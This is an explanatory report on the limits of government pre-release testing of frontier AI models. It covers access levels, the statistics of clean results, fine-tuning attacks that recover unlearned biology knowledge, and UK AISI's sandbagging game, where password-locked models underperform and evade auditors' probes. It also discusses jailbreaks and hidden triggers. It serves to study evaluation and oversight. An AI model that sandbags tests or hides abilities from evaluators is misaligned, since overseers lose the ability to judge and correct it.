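# What government AI institutes can and cannot observe in frontier models

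## What government institutes test and what a clean result is worth

Government AI institutes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for abilities that could cause serious harm and for weaknesses in the models' safeguards. They try to test a model before it goes on sale, while its developer can still change it or hold it back. Britain and the United States each run an institute, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up something similar.

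The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It says it has £66 million a year, and by the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models.

Its American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute, under the Biden administration, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers use the name CAISI. The Associated Press reported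 in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives, and no permanent leader.

Both institutes test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. UK AISI also studies how well safeguards hold, how far models can act on their own, and how models affect people's beliefs and emotional lives. The American center's stated remit is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it towards "demonstrable risks". The center also assesses Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. It needs permission to test the closed models of the leading American developers, but it didn't for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because anyone can download that model's weights, the numbers that make up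 the trained model.

### Agreements in place of law

Neither institute can demand a model. UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a programme under which developers may give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House settled the details in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

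Both governments have presented cooperation as a strength. The American order warns against burdensome regulation. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's work was rooted in its partnerships with the companies. The European Commission, which has legal powers over such models, is the exception. Developers have their own reasons to take part, since a state body can bring classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that company testers lack.

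CAISI's agreements show how much access developers will give voluntarily. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, including the earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The public has no such access. But the developer decides what to hand over, and access can lapse for reasons outside the institute's control. UK AISI's access lapsed in autumn 2026, when the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until a US review. NDTV Profit reported the reversal of that policy in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

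UK AISI's testing is harder to observe from outside. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have chosen to confirm some individual cases. One told the House of Lords in June that the institute had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, and another named Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. For most models, an outsider who hears nothing from UK AISI cannot tell whether the model passed, failed or never reached the institute.

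### The course of a pre-release test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a few weeks and agrees to let the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published before it changed its name, gives the fullest public description of what happens next. It describes a pilot scheme and an ideal, so real tests may well be messier.

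The institute does most of its thinking before it has access to the model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the human results for comparison and a draft of the report, and research directors and outside advisers review them. The institute calls this preregistration. In science, preregistration usually guards against fitting the hypothesis to the data, but the institute does it mostly because nobody has time to design an experiment once access opens.

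The developer then opens access, typically through an interface to a model that stays on its own servers. UK AISI asks for both the version that customers will get and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also asks for a way to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and regular talks with the developer's testers. Inside the institute, the company and the exercise each have a code name, and only people on a named list know about the work.

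Automated tests come first. Some are sets of questions, and another language model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. Others give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer system and finding a hidden string of text. These runs take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, the institute moves to a second tier, which takes another one to two weeks. Here staff work by hand on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get the most out of the model. A large jump calls for a third tier of several weeks, with full red-teaming, in which specialists try to extract harmful help from the model. A red-teamer may work through the known steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad aim such as making a lot of money and see how far the model will go.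 This tier can also include trials that compare people using the model with people using only internet search.

Findings go first to the developer, ideally in time to act on them. The developer gets more specific feedback than anyone else, learning which attack got through and on what kind of request. But UK AISI wants to keep its full methods private and asks developers not to log its queries, because a company that knew the test questions could train on them, deliberately or not. At the time of writing, the institute was also still working out how to tell companies about findings that involve national security.

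The second recipient is the institute's own government. In Britain, the results reach national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's testing factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025). CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them.

The public sees test results after governments and companies do, and sees less of them. UK AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it worked for two years before publishing its first general overview, in December 2025, and that until then it had shared its results mainly with government and companies. Much of that overview gives combined results, and it doesn't name the two systems whose safeguards it compares. CAISI published assessments of particular models for a time, then stopped, and the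 Associated Press reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026. The same report describes CAISI staff as informally answering to the White House. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

### What the tester gets

People in the field sort access by how far the tester can see into the model. With black-box access the tester sends inputs and reads outputs and sees nothing of the internals. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control. With white-box access the tester can examine and alter the weights and the activations, the internal signals that arise as the model processes a text, either directly or through an interface. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,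 drew the boundaries in more detail than most:

| Level | What falls under it, following Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Querying the model before release; earlier saved versions (checkpoints); a helpful-only model; the model's reasoning text; switching off the filters on inputs and outputs |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word-piece; a view of some activations; the filters' verdicts |
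| White-box | Full power to view and change activations; fine-tuning towards an objective that the tester defines; direct inspection of the filters |

The top row, black-box access, is broad. It includes even a tester who queries a helpful-only model with every filter off, which is far more access than any customer has. A reader who knows only that a test was black-box therefore can't tell much about how hard it was. The lower rows matter because they allow techniques that no amount of querying can replace.

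Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects, one of which is depth of access to the model. Another is information about the model, which covers what went into the training data, which tools and instructions the released product will have, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards are in place. This information can be as little as a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Limited information can lead testers to misinterpret results. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because the developer's standing instructions forbid a reply, and a tester who has not seen those instructions can confuse the two.

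The remaining aspect is time, which ranges from no access before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days. When time is short, testers rely on existing tests and basic prompting, and they cannot repeat a run that went wrong.

More of one aspect can partly make up for less of another. For example, a tester who sees the model's probabilities needs fewer repeated samples for a precise estimate, which saves days. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that the three aspects generally do not replace each other. A team with only four days can make little use of long documentation, and even the best documentation will not reveal a hidden backdoor that shows only in the model's internals.

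Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and staff have to supervise the outside testers. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other audited industries could address most of these concerns. But they had only public information about the access companies now grant, so their account of current practice may be inaccurate.

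### The arithmetic of a clean result

A clean result is a test that finds no danger. Either there was none, or the test missed it, and Bayes' rule gives the balance between the two. Let *p* be the probability before the test that the model has some dangerous capability. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects the capability if the capability is there, and *f* the probability of a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the capability is present all the same is

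*p*(1 − *s*) / ( *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) )

If *p* is 20% and *f* is zero, both illustrative figures, then 200 out of 1,000 such models have the capability. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 catches 180 of them and misses 20. The 800 models without it also come out clean, so 20 of the 820 clean results are wrong, or 2.4%. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the test misses 100 models, and 100 of the 900 clean results are wrong, or 11%. At 0.2, it misses 160, and 160 of the 960 clean results are wrong, or 17%. That is only slightly below the initial 20%, so a minister who reads that testers found no dangerous capability has learned very little, however carefully they worked.

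The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability before the test | After a clean result, sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 44% |

As models improve, the probability that they have a given capability before testing rises, so a clean result on the same test leaves more risk. In late 2023, models completed UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time; by the end of 2025, the figure was 50%. If the starting probability rises from 20% to 50%, the test's sensitivity must rise from 0.9 to 0.975 to keep the probability after a clean result at 2.4%.

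Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. If the probability that a model has a dangerous capability starts at 20%, two clean results at a sensitivity of 0.5 lower it to about 6%, provided the tests fail independently. If both fail for the same reason, such as neither team being able to get past the same filter, the probability stays at the 11% left by the first test. UK AISI's tiered testing has a related weakness, which the institute lists as an open question. A light test that misses a capability also prevents the heavier test that might have found it. If the automated tier flags 60% of dangerous models and the later tiers catch 90% of those, the whole procedure catches 54%.

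Nobody can measure a test's sensitivity on a new model, because that would require already knowing what the model can do. UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a motivated attacker might. It also judged the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe.

### Missing the danger and testing the wrong thing

Limits on access can undermine a clean result in two ways. First, they make the test less sensitive, so it may miss a dangerous capability the model has because the tester lacks the time, tools or unfiltered version needed to bring it out. Second, they may leave the institute testing a different system from the one people will use, in which case even a correct result from an excellent test may not apply to the system in use.

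The model an institute tests can differ from the one in use without any intent to deceive. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until its release, so longer tests have to start on an earlier version, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this version may differ too much from the final one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on such earlier versions, but concedes that nobody has settled how similar they must be to the final model. After release, the developer may add web search or a longer memory. It may also give its own staff a stronger model than the one it sends to the institute.

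A weak test and a test of the wrong version need different remedies. Suppose that when the model in use has a dangerous capability, the version tested has it only half the time. Even a perfect test of that version would then catch only half the cases. If the starting probability that the model in use has the capability is 20%, a clean result lowers it to 11%, as would a test of the right version that catches half the cases. Another month of testing the wrong version would not help, and neither would white-box access to it. A team that has the right version for only two days is still limited in what it can learn.

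Whether a test condition makes a result more or less informative sometimes depends on the question. Testing a model with its safeguards on is a poor way to find out what the model is able to do, but the right way to find out what an ordinary customer can get out of the product. Testing a helpful-only model suits the first question and not the second.

### Why positive findings hold up better

A positive finding avoids most of these problems. If a red-teamer with three days and only black-box access gets a model to break into a test network, the model can do it. More time or deeper access might have shown that the model can do worse, but the original finding would still hold. In the formula, when false alarms are impossible, a positive result means the probability that the model has the capability is 100%, whatever the test's sensitivity.

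Tests sometimes produce false alarms. An automated grader can mark a wrong answer as right, and a laboratory puzzle may be a poor stand-in for a real attack. If 5% of harmless models trigger false alarms and the starting probability of danger is again 20%, a positive result means an 82% chance of real danger at a sensitivity of 0.9, but only 50% at 0.2. In practice, people can reduce this uncertainty by checking the positive result, whereas a clean result contains no successful attack to rerun. The developer can repeat the institute's attack, and an expert can read the output and judge whether the instructions would work.

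Positive findings don't always apply to the released model either. A weakness in a preview version's safeguards may be gone by release, often because the institute reported it. An ability that appears only in a helpful-only model may remain unavailable to customers as long as the safeguards hold.

UK AISI's work on jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards, shows why finding one is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, and those findings stand regardless of what access it had. But the expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A tester who budgeted ten times the effort needed for the earlier model would have given up on the later one and wrongly reported that its safeguards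 held.

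## Querying a model and examining its weights

Black-box testing works well for things a model does often. It works badly for rare behaviour, and the reason is arithmetic.

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each query, and the tester sends *n* independent queries. Each query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

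If a model gives harmful instructions an average of once in 1,000 queries, a tester who sends 500 queries has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour, and one who sends 3,000 has a 5% chance. If the rate is once in 100,000, a tester who sends 3,000 queries has a 97% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs roughly 3/*p* queries, where *p* is the probability of the behaviour per query. At the lower rate, that is 300,000 queries. A product that answers ten million such queries a day would show the behaviour about 100 times a day at that rate.

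Tests of long tasks have the same problem, with far fewer attempts. A simulated cyberattack can take a model hours, so a tester may run it only a few times. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all ten attempts in a test will fail about 60% of the time. An attacker who can try 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Real testing can be more or less effective than the formula implies. Red-teamers look for prompts that are likely to work rather than drawing them at random, which can raise *p* a great deal. But 3,000 rewordings of one request are far from 3,000 independent queries. Some behaviour also appears only under a condition that the test never meets, such as when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase or the model fails to recognise that it is being tested. Then *p* is zero for every prompt the tester sends, so more queries don't help.

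### The argument for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the argument that later work on deeper access builds on. They compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Testers can't try every possible input, so they choose prompts based on their own ideas about which ones matter, and those ideas shape the results. Outside testers also can't separate the parts of a system, so when a harmful request fails, they can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it was the cause. And a developer who learns the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

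Companies had publicly taken the opposite position. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but their paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments. Experiments came later, and Casper co-wrote one of the main experimental papers as well as the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, so these works are not fully independent.

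### What each kind of access adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The text shows a tester only a single draw from those probabilities. If the tester can also see the probabilities, they can multiply those of each token in a given answer to get the chance of the whole answer from one pass through the model, even if it is one in 100,000. For example, if a model picks a certain option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, while the probabilities give the 30% directly.

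Token probabilities reduce false negatives caused by unlucky sampling. But the tester has to specify the answer in advance, and a harmful plan can be worded in many ways. When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that preceding reasoning, so testers still need some repeated sampling.

Fine-tuning addresses a different failure, in which the model has the knowledge but its training suppresses it. A little further training can be enough to bring that knowledge out. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on ten examples could get GPT-3.5 past its refusals, and because GPT-3.5 was a closed model, the researchers did this without having its weights. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues group it with white-box access.

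Activations matter when the output alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may produce the same text as a model that doesn't know the answer. A tester can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, then apply it while the model takes a test. The tester can also change the activations directly to see whether the model does something that no prompt had brought out.

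Gradients help testers find prompts that would work but that nobody has thought of. A gradient measures how a small change to an input, or to a weight, would change a chosen output. A search program can use gradients to find a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply, whereas a tester limited to queries has to guess and check. As a partial substitute, that tester can run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. Casper and colleagues list such transfer attacks among the techniques that need only queries, though a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

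### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes to alter the model itself. They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a model's knowledge of one topic and leave the rest intact. They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

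They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five worked through prompts, and six changed the weights or activations. The measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help with weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. These are the scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
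|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester with only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, since 28% is close to what guessing would score. Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. Tamper attack resistance was the only method in the table that withstood fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so much that it often had trouble producing fluent text.

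The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is very little training in which to teach a field, which suggests that the attacks uncovered knowledge the model already had. Some of the training texts were biology papers, however, so it is hard to rule out completely that the model learned new biology from them.

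For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI also supplied its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the co-authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the models. This suggests that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might bring out, even where no attacker could fine-tune the model. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, since the secret attack did better than fine-tuning on five models.

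The comparison probably understates the disadvantage of a tester who can only query a model. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find their prompts, so that tester could not have run them on a closed model. However, every model in the study came from one small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Nine models were too few to establish whether success with one kind of attack predicted success with another.

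### UK AISI's sandbagging game

Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test although it could do better, is a harder case than unlearning, which a developer does to a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled people could detect sandbagging. The paper is by researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, most of them at UK AISI.

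A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated a much weaker model on a broad range of tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was an indent of two spaces instead of four in the description of the available tools.

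The remaining three models were benign, but the red team made them confusing. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the weak Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look bigger.

A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations, but could not train the models. It judged one of the five correctly. It caught Oak, but it also accused all three benign models and cleared Cedar, a sandbagger, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Because the blue team accused every benign model, its accusations were not evidence of sandbagging, however confident it was. Its confidence was probably somewhat inflated, because the rules required it to be at least 90% sure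 of each sandbagger to win.

In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores jumped. The team now caught Cedar and dropped its accusation against Maple, but it also talked itself out of its correct verdict on Oak. The final result was two out of five. The researchers examined ten methods in all, three of them only after the game had ended:

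| Method | Access needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Queries | Cedar's mistakes looked like a weak model's; benign models looked suspicious |
| Prompting for better performance | Queries | Some benign models improved more than Cedar did |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Queries | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than benign models |
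| Deception probes | Activations | Pointed to Cedar; misfired on double negatives; missed Oak |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Activations | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Small and unreliable improvements |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into readable features (after the game) | Activations | Some suggestive features, but a risk of false alarms |
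| Training on one correct answer to the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers; some benign models improved too |
| Training on a different test | Fine-tuning | Exposed Cedar but not Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No improvement in either sandbagger |

All three query-only methods failed, as did several of the others. In the first phase, the deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on these scores. It had some reason for doubt, since the same probes also fired on Baobab's double negatives. On Oak, the probes scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it.

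Adding noise multiplied accuracy by an average of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, a difference too small to rely on. When the researchers applied the sparse autoencoder to the unmodified Llama model during tests, the most active feature concerned declining unethical requests, although the model had declined nothing. A blue team that saw this in a suspect model could easily have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

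Even the most successful method, training on one correct answer, was a poor detector. It raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 percentage points, so the blue team kept accusing Baobab. It raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The blue team never saw the Oak result because it ran out of time before training any model on the puzzles.

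Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving that it occurred. An institute that wants to know how well a model can carry out a task can train the model on a correct answer and record the new score, without settling whether it was sandbagging. But the method needs a correct answer to train on. For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write one, and Oak shows that training on an easier test may not carry over.

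The game was harder on black-box methods than on white-box ones. The red team could train its models to get past black-box checks, but the rules barred it from training them against white-box detectors, so a determined adversary might do better against probes than the red team did. The red team also built the underperformance directly into the models, so they could underperform without reasoning about it in text that a tester could read. In an easier practice round, with cruder sandbaggers and no distracting habits, the blue team caught one of two from transcripts alone and had no false positives. The two rounds included only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate any method's sensitivity.

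### Open-weight models

Both experiments used open-weight models. An institute can download and test such models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, without permission. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. With the weights on its own computers, an institute can send as many queries as its hardware allows, fine-tune the model, read its activations and compute gradients. The developer can't see the test questions or end the testing. A different team can repeat the work a year later on exactly the same model.

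Fine-tuning is also the more realistic test for open-weight models, because a malicious user can do it too. Developers haven't always tested for this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not mention attacks that alter the model.

A model's weights don't come with the training data or the developer's own test results. Once a developer has published the weights, an institute's findings come too late to affect the release, because nobody can recall the copies. The institute can still warn its government and the public, and tell the developer what to change in the next model. Even without a testing agreement, institutes can examine a Chinese model with published weights more deeply than the closed models of companies that cooperate with them.

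### What the institutes have had from closed developers

Most documented access to closed models is black-box, including CAISI's access to versions with reduced safeguards. UK AISI asks for the ability to fine-tune models, but that isn't evidence that any developer has agreed.

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary audits of leading closed systems had involved queries and limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators were still often restricted to queries, sometimes with access to the model's reasoning text.

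These accounts don't show whether either institute has ever fine-tuned a closed frontier model or read its activations. A confidential agreement could have allowed this without outsiders knowing. If UK AISI hasn't done the same with closed models, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason, because its staff took part in both experiments.

### The developers' case and the replies to it

Developers worry first about theft. A frontier model's weights take an enormous investment to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues note that even partial access, such as to activations and gradients, can help someone work out a model's internal parameters. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry one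 company's methods to another.

Providing secure access also takes up the developer's staff time. Employees have to build it, supervise its use and answer questions, often in the last weeks before a release. The people who know how to do this may be the ones the company can least spare.

Most of the replies depend on letting testers use the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Testers could also work at the developer's offices, on its machines. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, which would reduce negotiation over each test, and a single coordinator at the company. Some of the more ambitious technical solutions aren't ready. Secure enclaves, protected computing environments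 that would let both sides keep secrets from each other, still need to become more efficient and easier to run.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to turn this general worry into specific risks and controls. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The framework rates each combination of access type and harm as low, medium or high risk. The harms include model theft, tampering, stolen passwords and access that stays open after a test ends.

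Every type of access carries some risk in these ratings, including plain queries, which someone can use to find jailbreaks or to collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done the latter. Read access to the model's internals is rated high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Write access, the ability to change the internals, is rated the riskiest overall because an intruder could remove safety features or plant a backdoor.

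This is a problem for the institutes, because write access includes fine-tuning, which was the most effective way to reveal hidden ability in both experiments. But the rating depends on what happens to the altered model. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers doesn't change the model that customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. The RUSI framework itself recommends fine-tuning in an isolated environment, with access that expires automatically and checks on the evaluators' staff.

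Fine-tuning also needs less new infrastructure than the ranking might suggest. Developers already sell it as a service for some closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. An institute would need a version without the commercial service's filters, which might block training examples about weapons or hacking. But fine-tuning, the method that worked best in UK AISI's game, could still run through the kind of interface developers already operate, without developers sharing the weights.

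The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, and it fits government institutes less well in one respect. Its protections against theft include logging each session and reviewing the logs, which conflicts with UK AISI's request that developers not log its queries, some of which may draw on classified knowledge. An interface on the developer's servers protects the weights from the institute but makes it harder to protect the institute's tests from the developer. On-site testing on the developer's machines has the same problem.

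Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and most of the past incidents they cite did not involve third-party evaluation, so the size of the risk is uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason for developers to begin with narrow, supervised access and widen it as both sides gain experience, but a weak reason to refuse everything beyond queries. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so the law offers little help in deciding how much access to give.

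### Testing the system as users meet it

A developer can also argue that black-box testing measures the risk the product creates, because it uses the same channel as customers do. Customers of a closed model send prompts and receive replies. They can't read activations, and they can retrain the model only within limits, if at all. A test result that depends on altering the weights therefore describes a system that no customer has.

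The figures from Che and colleagues partly support this argument. After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack reached 28% on the biology test, and altering the model reached 66%. If the model were a closed product, a developer could fairly say that 28% was closer to what customers could get out of it at the time. A minister who read only the 66% figure would overestimate the immediate danger.

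But the 28% depends on which five prompt attacks the researchers tried, and many more users will try others. A weakness that almost never appears in 3,000 test queries can appear every day once millions of people use the product. The argument also assumes that the model stays behind its interface. If the developer later sells fine-tuning, or if someone steals the weights, the higher figure becomes the relevant one. An institute could usefully report both figures and state what access each required. Casper and colleagues ask for this openness about access and methods because readers can't interpret a result without it.

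### Feedback from queries alone

An institute that can only query a model can still give the developer a working jailbreak, compare the model with older ones on the same tasks, and estimate an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If 3,000 independent queries of one kind produce no harmful reply, the rate of harmful replies to queries of that kind is probably below one in 1,000. Other kinds of query may have a higher rate.

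The institute often can't tell from queries alone why a model does badly on a dangerous task. The model may lack the knowledge, have learned to withhold it, or be underperforming on purpose. The institute also may not know whether the model or a filter stopped a request, unless the developer switches the filter off or supplies a helpful-only version of the model.

The same uncertainty remains after a developer tries to fix a problem. Suppose the institute reports that a model gives useful answers about a dangerous pathogen, the developer retrains the model, and the institute's prompts stop producing those answers. The institute can report that those prompts no longer work, and perhaps that a range of new ones failed too, but it can't tell the developer whether the knowledge is gone. In the biology experiment, a model that had lost its knowledge and a model that still had it would have given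 the same answers until somebody fine-tuned them.

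## Testing with safeguards switched off

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that a safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. An institute needs a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and it needs the protected system to test how well the safeguards hold.

Suppose an institute has 200 harmful tasks. The released model completes 10 of them, or 5%, and a version without safeguards completes 120, or 60%. If the 10 are among the 120, the safeguards stopped 110 of the 120 tasks that the model is able to do, or 92%. An institute with only the released model would see the 5% and could easily report that the model was weak. The table compares this model (A) with two others that have the same score when protected:

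| Model | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards | Tasks out of 200 open to an attacker who gets past half of the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 65 |
| B | 5% | 6% | 11 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 95 |

Nobody could tell the three apart by testing only the protected versions. A developer's next model could also go from A's ability to C's without changing the score the institute sees.

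### Removing refusals, switching off classifiers and jailbreaking

Developers usually protect a model with layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A tester can ask the developer to leave out the refusal training or switch off the classifiers, or can try to get past both by prompting.

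| Method | What it changes | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | The model's training | Whether the model differs from the released one in other ways |
| Classifiers off | The system around the model | Whether the model is still refusing or holding back |
| Jailbreak | Only the prompt | Whether a better prompt would have brought out more |

Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the weights, so the tester works with the model that the developer plans to sell, but that model still has its refusal training. A tester can count open refusals in the transcripts, but a vague or incomplete answer could result from either refusal training or a lack of knowledge. Using a helpful-only model mostly removes that doubt, provided the classifiers are also off. An institute that can fine-tune a model could also remove the refusals itself.

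A successful jailbreak shows that the model has the ability being tested and that its safeguards failed, but a failed jailbreak is weak evidence about either. Jailbreaking also takes skilled staff time, and the odd prompts that get past a safeguard may make the model's answers worse. An institute with a helpful-only version of the model can check for this by giving it the same task in plain words and comparing its answer with the jailbroken one.

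Testers also have to take the developer's word that every safeguard is off. They can check for some safeguards by sending requests that the released product always blocks, but a safeguard that weakens answers without blocking them would be harder to notice.

### The objection that a helpful-only model is a different model

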